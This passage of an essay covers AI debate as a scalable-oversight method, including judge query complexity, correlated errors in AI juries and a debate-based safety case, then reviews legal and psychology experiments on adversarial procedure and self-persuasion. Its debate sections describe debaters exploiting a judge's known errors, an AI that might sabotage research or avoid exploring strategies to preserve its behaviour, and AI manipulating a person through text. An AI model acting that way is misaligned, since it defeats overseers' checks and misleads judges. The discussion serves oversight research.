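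It isn't clear how often obfuscated arguments would come up in practice. Irving thinks most experiments since 2018 have been too small or too weak in other ways to detect the problem, and he hopes researchers will build sets of questions designed to provoke it.

### How little the judge has to read

Even if the debaters are able to be honest, human judges have limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) introduces a measure called debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. For problems that debate can settle, this number grows only logarithmically with the size of the question.

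If a circuit of *s* simple logic gates could compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a circuit with a billion gates, that is 33 bits, about as much information as seven letters. The ledger example shows roughly why the number is so small. Each split halves the part in dispute, so doubling the number of entries adds only one split.

The measure counts how many bits the judge reads, not how hard they are to understand. One of the 33 bits might be the answer to a question such as whether a contract is fair. Irving and colleagues had raised a similar worry about a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters could narrow their disagreement to a single inference in a branch of mathematics the judge had never studied, and the judge would have to check its logic without knowing what most of the words meant. A judge who reads so little also has no other information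 to rely on if he gets one of the bits wrong.

### Mistakes that debaters can use

If the judge in the ledger case randomly misreads about one entry in 1,024, about one debate in 1,024 will go wrong, since he reads only one entry per debate. He could reduce the error rate further by asking two colleagues to read the entry as well.

Now suppose that the judge reads every entry correctly except one, where the ink has faded and he always takes £100 for £700. Clara can then claim that the whole ledger comes to £51,800, which is £600 too much, and put the extra £600 in that entry. Dev has to pursue the false total split by split, which leads the judge to the one entry he misreads. The judge sees £700 and rules for Clara. He still misreads only one entry in 1,024, but if Clara knows which one, she can win every time.

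Debate makes this worse than an ordinary spot check would, because it is designed to bring the judge to the most contested point. In the previous section's model of a jury that misread some of the facts, searching harder only made the jury more confident of the wrong answer. Here a single misreading is enough to produce the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues mention a common source of such errors, people's tendency to accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion.

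According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors by the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Irving and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that a majority vote among several judges might be better than relying on one.

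The benefit of adding jurors depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each juror is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of eleven is right 98.8% of the time. If they all go wrong on the same 20% of questions, a jury of any size is right 80% of the time. Even that figure assumes that nobody picks the questions, and a debater who knows which mistakes the jurors share will try to steer every debate towards them.

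Recent tests suggest that AI judges tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors within juries of language models, on a scale where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the jurors always fail together. On one benchmark, juries of Qwen3 models scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and juries of MiniMax models between 0.66 and 0.71. By the standard formula for correlated samples, nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about one independent vote, and nine with a correlation of 0.7 to about 1.4. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent when the models all had the same instructions.

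*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar result. It tested juries that took the median of several models' verdicts, and none clearly did better than its best member. On 83 questions that a specialised judging model called Jev had got confidently wrong, the median verdict of three large models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek matched Jev's wrong answer 82 times. Some of this agreement could be because the official answers were wrong, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one company's model will catch another's mistakes.

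People may make better jurors than AI models. Carro and colleagues had groups of judges read debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. With weighted voting, the accuracy of human groups rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the methods they tried with panels of three to seven models significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. Single human judges also improved by about 16 percentage points after reading a debate, so this was not a strong test of whether using a jury helps.

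In these experiments, AI judges also discussed their verdicts with each other. In panels of similar models, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels. However, none of the debaters had been trained to exploit a particular panel, and a panel's shared weaknesses would matter most after such training.

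### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what one would look like for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developers would train the system through debate to be honest. The case then rests on four claims:

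1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while the company is using it.
4. The company can tolerate some mistakes.

The first claim needs what Hilton and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that training has made the system try a wide enough range of strategies. Training can't reward a better argument that the system never tries, and a system might deliberately avoid trying one to preserve its current behaviour. The second claim needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, and judges whose errors the debaters can't exploit. Developers would support the third claim by continuing to train the system after deployment.

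The fourth claim limits the case to settings where occasional errors are tolerable. If one bad experiment in a thousand wastes a week, the company can notice and correct the problem, but a system that is honest nearly all the time is not safe enough when one bad action could do irreversible harm. The sketch is useful mainly because it shows how much besides the debate has to go right. A theorem about optimal play supports only part of the second claim, and only for judges who check their one step correctly.

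Irving, who worked on the safety case while at the UK's AI Security Institute, is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, he debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be disastrous. *Transcript*, by the online forum user gustaf (2026), records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs they thought the other would reject, raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

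People who accept all the same theorems could still disagree about whether debate would work in practice. Someone has to find the judges, test them for shared errors, notice when the debaters have begun to exploit one, and stop the training if it can't be fixed. Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper cites an older and more direct worry from Yudkowsky, who argued in 2002 that a sufficiently capable AI could talk a person into doing something dangerous using text alone. They proposed keeping each statement short, so that a debater would need many statements to manipulate the judge and the opponent would have time to point out the attempt. This might work if the judge can still take the warning seriously.

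## Experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

In the early 1970s, researchers began comparing adversarial and inquisitorial procedure by having students play lawyers, witnesses and judges. In adversarial procedure, rival lawyers gather and present the evidence, while in inquisitorial procedure a neutral official does most of this. The experiments tested what people actually do, whereas economists can assume that advocates search as hard as their pay justifies and that judges draw sensible conclusions from silence.

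### Who questions the witness

Suppose a driver has killed a cyclist and a woman at a bus stop saw it happen. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* explains how inquisitorial and adversarial courts would hear her. In most of continental Europe, she is the court's witness. The judge, who has already read a file summarising what she knows, lets her tell the story in her own words, asks his questions, and then allows the lawyers to add theirs. A lawyer who coached her beforehand would come close to committing a crime. In an American court, one side calls her, often after its lawyer has gone over her testimony with her. While the jury listens, that lawyer asks narrow questions to bring out whatever helps, and the other side's lawyer tries to cast doubt on her story or get something useful from it.

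A judge who has read the file tends to start the trial with a theory and may be more receptive to answers that fit it. Jurors can keep an open mind for longer, but they may never get to ask a witness the question they most want answered. Damaska thought it would be rash to conclude from what psychologists knew in 1975 that either procedure was better at finding the truth.

In *Procedural Justice*, their 1977 review of the early experiments, Diamond and Zeisel add that adversarial and inquisitorial systems differ less than their names suggest. Continental courts also have opposing lawyers, who propose most of the evidence. The main difference is who asks the questions. The experiments mostly compared purer versions of the two systems than any country uses.

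### One reader or two

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether adversarial presentation offsets a judge's prior bias. They asked college students to decide whether a man who had used force in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. Every student heard the same fifty short statements, half favouring the accused and half against him. In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense" and read out twenty-five statements each. In the inquisitorial version, one person read all fifty.

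Half of the students had first heard a series of other cases, most involving unlawful conduct, so that they would expect this man to be guilty too. These students convicted significantly more often when they heard one reader than when they heard two, and the gap was widest halfway through, when they had heard only the incriminating statements. Among the other students, the number of readers made no significant difference. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what a partisan says and are less critical of someone they take to be neutral.

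Everyone heard the same statements, so the second reader didn't help by finding anything new or exposing a mistake. The experiment shows only that people weigh the same facts differently when rivals present them. Damaska also objected that the students had to take every statement as true, which made their task closer to hearing closing speeches than to judging evidence. And the "inquisitorial" judges asked no questions.

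His other objection was that the case had no right answer. The defendant may have been guilty, in which case the students who followed their bias were correct. A procedure that prevents three wrongful convictions and causes ten wrongful acquittals makes more mistakes overall, even if most people would prefer it.

### Buying facts

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, the same researchers (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers preparing a similar case. A man called Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor of a tavern, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The students bought facts about the fight with points they believed were worth money, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

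Half the students were partisans, who would earn more if their client won. The others were neutral. They were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. The researchers also set the share of favourable facts among those each student bought at 25%, 50% or 75%.

Partisans did not search harder in general. They bought significantly more facts than neutral lawyers only when the evidence was going against them, averaging about 26 facts to the neutral lawyers' 20. They then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral lawyers passed on roughly the mixture they had found. The researchers matched students into pairs afterwards to see what a judge would have received from both sides together:

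| Facts found that favour A | Judge's share for A: both lawyers neutral | Both partisan | Only A's lawyer partisan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | about 25% | about 36% | about 33% |
| 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 60% |
| 75% | about 75% | about 64% | about 88% |

The 36% comes almost entirely from the extra searching. When the opposing lawyer was also partisan, a lawyer with a weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favourable. A lawyer with a strong case bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each lawyer reports only the favourable facts, the weak side supplies about 35% of what the judge sees. Froeb and Kobayashi's jury, which counts the facts it hears, gets the right answer only if both sides search equally, which these lawyers did not do.

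Lind and colleagues thought extra searching by the lawyer with the weaker case might be a useful correction, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative. Suppose two lawyers have found 20 facts between them, 5 favoring A and 15 favoring B. A's lawyer is worried and examines 12 more.

- If the facts as a whole are evenly split, about 6 of the 12 will help A. The judge hears 11 facts for A and 15 for B, or 42% for A. This is closer to the true 50% than the original 25% was.
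- If only a quarter of all the facts favour A, about 3 of the 12 will help. The judge hears 8 against 15, or 35% for A, when the first 20 facts had already given the right impression.

A neutral investigator who examined the same 12 facts and reported them all would show the judge a favourable share of 34% in the first case and 25% in the second. The partisan's selective report is better when the early evidence was misleading and worse when it was accurate, and the judge usually can't tell which. In the experiment, the researchers kept the favourable share at 25% however many facts a student bought, so buying more could only move the judge away from that figure.

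*Adversarial Decision Making* reports a similar result from a mathematical model, in which the court's errors favour the party with the less likely interpretation of the evidence. The bias disappears as the court gets better at telling which interpretation is more likely.

The experiment also counts against the claim that rival lawyers bring out more facts. The judge would have received between 18 and 20 different facts on average under every arrangement, with no reliable difference between arrangements. Neutral lawyers searched conscientiously without a bonus, unlike Dewatripont and Tirole's investigator. But these lawyers were students with an afternoon to spend on one interesting case. Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that partisans would behave in practice as they had in the experiment. An overworked public defender who sees that a case is going badly might seek a plea bargain and spend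 the time on a client with better chances.

Partisans passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when they faced another partisan than a neutral lawyer, which surprised the researchers. Lind and colleagues suspected that facing another partisan made them so keen to win that they mistook unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Partisans who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured their side did tend to pass on more unfavourable facts. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) proposes that adversarial roles distort how lawyers interpret evidence more generally. Diamond and Zeisel suggested instead that a lawyer may prefer to mention an unfavourable fact before the other side does. Defence lawyers often ask their own clients about their criminal records for this reason.

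### What an interview does to a witness

A witness's memory is easier to change than the facts in Lind and colleagues' study, which lawyers could hide but not alter. In *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, Sheppard and Vidmar (1980) showed students a film of a fight. Other students then interviewed these witnesses, acting either as a lawyer for one of the parties or as a neutral lawyer. A week after seeing the fight, the witnesses testified. In two studies, with 52 and 51 witnesses, those interviewed by a partisan lawyer gave testimony that leaned towards that lawyer's client.

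Damaska had described how this could happen without anyone lying. A witness notices what the interviewer hopes to hear and fills a gap in her memory with something that fits. By the time she reaches court, she may remember the addition as part of what she saw. He thought all questioning carried some risk of this, but that one-sided questioning increased it.

Distortions in the testimony a judge hears will cancel out only if both sides have witnesses and influence them equally. Cross-examination may reveal that a witness has changed her story, but Damaska notes that it can also make an accurate witness look unreliable. A hearing can therefore be balanced even though the lawyers on both sides have made the evidence worse.

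### Which side knows the secret

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) came closer to comparing the two procedures as whole systems. A referee decided a dispute in which one party deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that would show it. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the investigation and the referee kept quiet until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee investigated and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

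Which procedure worked better depended on what the deserving party knew. Suppose Sam winds back a van's mileage counter and sells the van to Priya. If only Sam knows about the counter, Priya is like the experiment's uninformed party. In that condition, the inquisitorial procedure revealed the truth more often and produced more accurate decisions. But if Priya has noticed that the pedals look too worn for the stated mileage, she is like a deserving party with a clue. In that condition, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

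It makes sense that a clue should help an advocate more than a referee, because Priya wants her money back and now knows what to ask about. It is less obvious why the referee does better when only Sam has a clue. Perhaps people find it harder to stonewall the person about to rule on their case than the person suing them.

In some disputes the hidden fact never came out, and the referee had to decide anyway. Shin's model predicts that adversarial procedure should be more accurate in these cases if one party is better informed, because the judge can learn from that party's silence. Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, tested this on part of the same data and found instead that inquisitorial referees were more accurate. They also found that adversarial referees were more inclined to split the disputed sum equally. The equal splits fit Dewatripont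 and Tirole's prediction that advocates push decisions towards the middle. They also suggest why Shin's prediction failed, since a referee who splits the money equally has drawn no conclusion from the silence.

### Two experts and a maths problem

In a trial that depends on technical evidence, jurors may have to choose between two experts who both seem knowledgeable. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested whether hearing from two experts helps jurors, using multiple-choice problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Students acting as jurors had a minute to choose between two answers or leave the problem blank, gaining 50 cents for a right answer and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Two other students, acting as experts, saw the correct answer first and each told the jurors which answer to pick.

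One expert earned 50 cents for every juror who got the answer right and lost 50 cents for every juror who got it wrong. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Jurors knew how the experts were paid but not which was which, and either expert could lie. In theory the jurors should have ignored both experts, because jurors couldn't know whom to believe if the experts disagreed, and experts who agreed could both be lying.

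Jurors did better than a control group whose members worked alone. The improvement came mainly from problems on which both experts told the truth, even though one of them would lose money by doing so. Jurors seem to have assumed that any answer both rivals gave must be right, and such answers were right often enough for the assumption to help. This rule doesn't help in a dispute with assigned sides, because the parties never agree.

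Some variations helped jurors more:

- **A fine for lying.** The fines ranged from $1 to $15. With the usual eleven jurors, an expert could make at most $5.50 from a problem, so a $15 fine made lying pointless. A $1 fine did not. Moving one juror from the right answer to the wrong one was already worth $1 to the dishonest expert, so a lie that moved two jurors would still make a profit. Small fines could nevertheless work as well as large ones.
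- **A chance of verification.** The experimenters checked the statements, either always or half the time, and silently replaced any false ones with the correct answer. Some of the improvement was therefore automatic. Adding a small fine for anyone they caught made checking much more effective.
- **An exchange of reasons.** Each expert had up to three turns to explain an answer and respond to the other, and the jurors then read the transcript.

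The condition with an exchange of reasons is the most relevant to debate. The exchange did not make the experts more honest, and jurors in this condition always received conflicting answers. These jurors still made better decisions than jurors who heard conflicting answers without reasons, so they must have learned something from the arguments.

In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used the same experiments to find out which jurors benefited. When the experts gave only answers, jurors with low SAT maths scores still did worse than those with high scores. This gap closed when the experts also gave reasons. Fines and verification closed it too. But jurors who read the reasons still did worse on hard problems than on easy ones, and fines and verification didn't reliably close the gap between hard and easy problems either.

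These jurors had an advantage that real ones often lack, because someone who can't solve a maths problem in a minute may still recognise a correct solution when an expert points it out. Jurors find it much harder to recognise a badly designed scientific study, according to the experiments that Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence* summarises. Cross-examination did not make mock jurors more sensitive to flaws in an expert's research. Opposing experts identified the flaws when asked to testify, but their testimony seemed to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, rather than better at telling good research from bad.

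The exchange exposed the flaw, but the jurors didn't know what to do with it. A lawyer with a weak expert could exploit this by hiring a second expert to contradict the other side's good one.

### What people think is fair

Experimenters have also asked people which procedure they prefer, and the results are much more consistent. In one of Thibaut and Walker's studies, students took part in a business contest and then stood trial for spying on a competitor. Both the students and the observers favoured adversarial trials. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also favoured them when the researchers offered a choice of procedures. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects always prefer adversarial procedure, whichever system they are used to.

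People also chose the adversarial procedure before they knew which side they would be on, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the preference. Another experiment, with 99 male undergraduates who believed they were innocent, tested which features of the procedure they liked. Having two lawyers instead of one, having a lawyer on their side, and choosing the lawyer themselves each increased their satisfaction by about the same amount. Only the number of lawyers affected observers' satisfaction.

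None of these features makes a verdict correct. A defendant may reasonably want someone on his side even if a neutral investigator would get more cases right, and courts have good reason to care whether the losers accept the result. Someone using a dispute to find out whether a bridge is safe has less reason to care how the disputants feel about it. The students who played partisan lawyers for Lind and colleagues also rated their own conduct as less fair and more biased than the neutral lawyers rated theirs.

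### What the laboratory left out

The legal historian John Langbein thinks nobody designed the adversarial criminal trial to find the truth. In *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* (2003), he describes English trials of the early eighteenth century, in which the victim of a serious crime usually prosecuted in person and the accused had to answer without a lawyer. Prosecutors then began to use lawyers. The state offered £40 for convicting a highway robber and spared some criminals who testified against their accomplices, so witnesses had strong reasons to lie. In the 1730s judges responded by letting defence lawyers cross-examine prosecution witnesses.

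This gave the accused some protection against perjury. But as lawyers took over the defence, the accused gradually stopped speaking, and the court lost someone who often knew more about the events than anyone else there. Langbein would have preferred the continental approach of making neutral officials responsible for investigating. He argues that the English solution left two lasting defects: lawyers on both sides gain by suppressing or distorting evidence, and the richer side can do more of this and pay for a better investigation.

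The experiments largely leave out the second problem. Lind and colleagues' students all paid the same prices for facts, and none could outspend a poorer opponent by hiring investigators. The researchers let lawyers withhold what they found, but an opponent could buy facts from the same source. A real litigant may have the only copy of a damaging letter, and the other side may not know it exists. Block and colleagues found that the inquisitorial procedure did better in that situation.

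## Experiments on people who argue: assigned sides and sincere disagreement

Sheppard and Vidmar found that partisan lawyers can change what a witness remembers. Arguing a case may also change what the lawyers believe, but a trial can't reveal this because the court never asks a lawyer what she thinks of her client's case. Experimenters can ask, and since the 1950s they have repeatedly found that people who have to argue for a position come to believe more of it.

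Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, where the arguers had little practice and little reason to argue well. University debating tournaments are a harder test because the debaters are skilled and badly want to win. The organisers also already assign the sides at random.

### Fifteen minutes to prepare

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. In each round the organisers announce a motion, for example that the EU was wrong to introduce freedom of movement. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and then argue for about an hour in front of adjudicators, who rank the teams. The debaters answered surveys before the tournament, after preparing, and after the debate but before the adjudicators announced the result.

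They measured three things:

1. Factual beliefs. Debaters said how likely they thought it was that a statement was true, where its truth would help one side. One such statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.
2. Confidence. Debaters said how likely it was that the side proposing the motion would win most of the other debates on it. Their own debate didn't count, so this was a judgement about the case and not about their own skill.
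3. Attitudes. Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side.

The researchers paid for accuracy on the first two. If *r* is the probability a debater reported, and *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false, then:

- chance of winning the prize = 1 − (*R* − *r*)²

Under this rule a debater who is 60% sure does best by saying 60%.

Before the tournament, debaters who would later argue for a motion and those who would argue against it had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters for the motion rated facts favouring it as 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters against it did, and rated its chances of winning in the other rooms 6 points higher. The two groups showed no reliable difference in what they gave to charity.

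The debate didn't undo this. Afterwards the gap was about 5 points for facts and 8 points for confidence, and neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, since they could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8. On the second day, the gap for facts was still about 80% as large as right after the debate.

Political disagreement did shrink. Before the debate, people whose politics matched the motion rated the facts that favoured it about 5 points more likely than other people did, and afterwards the difference was about 1 point. Many debaters had been arguing against their own politics, so the debate gave them no reason to defend those views. Debate may therefore moderate the opinions people bring with them, but not the ones they are being scored on.

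At the two online tournaments, the researchers randomly varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize had no clear effect, but the penalty for small errors was slight. If 60% was right, a debater who would have said 60% before she had a side but says 67% afterwards lowers her chance of winning by about half a percentage point. With a €50 prize, that is an expected loss of 25 cents, which gives her little reason to re-examine her view.

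The effects were also only about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies, possibly because laboratory researchers choose topics that divide people. Debaters with above-median years of experience showed about half the shift in factual beliefs that the others did, but just as much extra confidence. Experience may have taught them to resist the shift, or the people most easily swayed by their own arguments may stop debating sooner. Schwardmann and colleagues found no sign that practice makes the shift worse, contrary to what Locke would have expected. The adjudicators, most of whom had debated themselves, predicted quite well how far debaters would talk themselves into their assigned positions.

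### Having a client is enough

The evidence suggests that it is difficult to argue for a client, even briefly, without coming to believe him, although law schools teach that lawyers can do this. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, assigned law students a side in a classroom argument and asked them to predict the outcome. Within 40 minutes their predictions favoured their own side, and reminding them that a prediction should be more neutral than a speech made no difference. Engel and Glöckner (2013), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, found the same bias in people who had finished acting as prosecutor or defence counsel and expected a substantial payment for predicting the court's ruling correctly.

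People in these roles spend their time thinking of arguments for one side, and this may be why their minds change, as Descartes thought. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, tested whether the role alone would change people's minds. In the first of their ten experiments, participants read about Harrison, a finance director on trial for stealing $1.5 million from his company. The researchers told some of them outright that he was guilty and others that he was innocent, then randomly assigned them to prosecute or defend him in a computer game, with bonuses for the best players. The game required no arguments. Defenders pressed the space bar to remove the word "guilty" from under Harrison's photograph, and prosecutors pressed it to remove the word "innocent".

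Participants also read about other things Harrison had done, such as returning extra change to a cashier or stealing an unlocked bicycle, and said whether each reflected his true self. Defenders said this of 77% of the good acts and 33% of the bad ones. Prosecutors said it of 48% of the good acts and 69% of the bad ones.

Professional lawyers did much the same. The researchers asked 200 of them to imagine working either for a chemical company or for a former employee it was suing over trade secrets. The lawyers never argued for anyone, but those assigned to the employee thought better of his character than those assigned to the company. In the last experiment, another group of lawyers could win $200 by correctly guessing whether the employee had stolen the secrets. The two sides still saw his character differently, but by less than before.

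A lawyer who thinks well of her client hasn't clearly made a mistake, because nobody knows what his true self is like. She may even serve him better for it. The experiments in which people predicted a court's decision are better evidence that advocates misjudge things, because a prediction can be wrong. But Melnikoff and Strohminger found that merely having a client had an effect, so thinking up arguments probably isn't the whole explanation. That effect may not be universal, since all the participants lived in the United States, and Melnikoff (2020), in *Reporting Summary*, warns against generalising to people from very different societies.

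This evidence doesn't settle Descartes's claim that long practice as an advocate doesn't make anyone a better judge, because nobody has randomly assigned people to spend years working as advocates.

### Experts who thought they had a side

Opposing expert witnesses who assess the same offender with the same test tend to give scores that help the side that hired them, even though courts expect an expert's opinion to be the same whoever is paying. This could just mean that lawyers look for experts who already agree with them.

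To rule that out, Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by sex offenders. All the experts scored the same four case files, but the researchers randomly assigned them to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence, as Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert will give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of half the time.

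Psychologists call this adversarial allegiance. It adds to the effect of shopping around for experts, and experts also choose which side they will work for. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would assess a defendant in a capital case for the defence but not for the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. A court may therefore hear from an expert who favoured one side before being hired and favoured it more afterwards.

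The allegiance effect was weaker when the test left less to the expert's discretion. According to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges*, the effect was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which relies on a clinician's impressions, than on a more structured instrument for predicting new offences.

Asking experts to reason more methodically seems to help less. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that they were working for the defence, the victim's side or the court. Half had to use a method developed for intelligence analysts. They listed the possible explanations of the child's statement, marked in a grid how well each piece of evidence fitted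 each explanation, and favoured the one with the least evidence against it. Participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those working for the victim's side did, and the method made no significant difference.

However, the two sides did not differ significantly in how credible they finally judged the statement to be. That is more encouraging than Murrie's result, but these participants knew they were in a study and earned a voucher worth a few euros, while Murrie's experts believed they had a real client. The experts knew that allegiance existed, but Murrie and Boccaccini report that they often didn't think it applied to them.

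### Four cards on a table

In the experiments so far, people argued for sides assigned at random. When people argue because they actually disagree, they sometimes do much better than they would alone. The best-known example is a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966.

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the claim is true of these four?

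| Card | What could be on the back | Turn it over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | An odd number would break the rule. | Yes |
| K | The rule applies only to vowels, so any number is allowed. | No |
| 4 | A vowel fits the rule. A consonant doesn't break it, since the rule never reserves even numbers for vowels. | No |
| 7 | A vowel would break the rule. | Yes |

The answer is E and 7. Most people choose E and 4, or just E. They look for cards that could agree with the rule and overlook the 7, which could refute it.

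In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. 9% of the individuals got it right, compared with 75% of the groups.

Group size alone can't easily explain this. If each student has a 9% chance of finding the answer alone, a group of five or six has roughly a 40% chance of including at least one who would. Even if that student always persuaded the others, only about 40% of groups should succeed. The sample is small (9% of 32 is three people), but the discussion seems to have produced correct answers that no member would have reached alone.

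Suppose Leila wants to turn over the 4, and Jon asks what she would conclude if there were a K on the back. She realises that she would conclude nothing. They may not have thought of the 7 yet, but they have started asking what would break the rule, which leads them to it. Jon doesn't need any authority to persuade Leila, because she can check his point herself.

People may not need to be on the same side to learn from one another. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* replaced conversation with competitive auctions, in which participants' financial interests could conflict. Participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups, and some of what they learned carried over to new problems. The paper attributes this to the pooling of information and to participants seeing what their choices earned.

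Moshman notes in a later review that a group can also be less rational than its members, and that a good outcome depends on the group's size and circumstances, and on respect for reasons and the people who offer them.

### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, which would explain why people who reason badly alone reason well together. A speaker wants to convince, so she looks for points in her favour and stops at the first one that seems good enough. A listener doesn't want to be misled, so he examines what he hears more strictly. On this theory, the speaker's bias saves effort as long as somebody answers back, because each person searches on one side and leaves the checking to the others. The bias becomes a problem when people reason alone, or only with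 people who agree with them.

An experiment supports the claim about double standards. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and write down an argument for each answer. The participants then assessed what they were told were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so they weren't rejecting arguments indiscriminately.

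One objection is that experiments on modern students show little about what reasoning evolved to do. The same results would fit a theory in which reasoning evolved to help groups find the truth and persuasion is only the means. Someone deciding whether to hold a debate hardly needs to know which theory is right.

It matters more whether listeners are as discerning as Mercier and Sperber say. Lord, Ross and Lepper showed in 1979 that people can judge evidence strictly without judging it fairly. They had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Both groups found fault with the study they disliked, and they ended up further apart than they began. Mercier and Sperber could answer that these people read alone, so nobody challenged their criticisms. But the tournament debaters also kept their biased beliefs,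 even though they faced live opponents for an hour and learned new arguments from them.

The evidence from debaters leaves it unclear how people persuade themselves. Mercier and Sperber think self-persuasion is a by-product of thinking up arguments for one side, because people are then impressed by how many there are. Schwardmann and colleagues tested this by counting arguments. Debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and the researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. A rival theory is that people deceive themselves in order to be more convincing. Adjudicators gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to suit their side, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

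### Appointing someone to disagree

If Mercier and Sperber are right, a group whose members all agree is likely to reason badly. Some organisations deal with this by appointing a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against whatever the group prefers.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared appointed dissenters with real ones. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case with three other people and learned that two of them also wanted to award a low amount. In some groups, the third wanted a high amount. Participants believed either that this was his true opinion or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted his arguments, which were the same in both conditions. Even so, the devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think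 of more support for the view they already held.

A devil's advocate may put people off because they don't know what he really thinks. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with what he was saying, and one known to agree with it. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three.

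The last comparison is the most surprising. Mill wanted students to hear arguments from people who believed them, and this advocate did believe them, but it didn't help enough. It may be the assignment that puts listeners off. In an interview, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is playing a role. A sincere dissenter can be persuaded and might persuade you. A devil's advocate will say the same things tomorrow whatever you answer. (AI debaters that argue against their own beliefs raise a similar question.)

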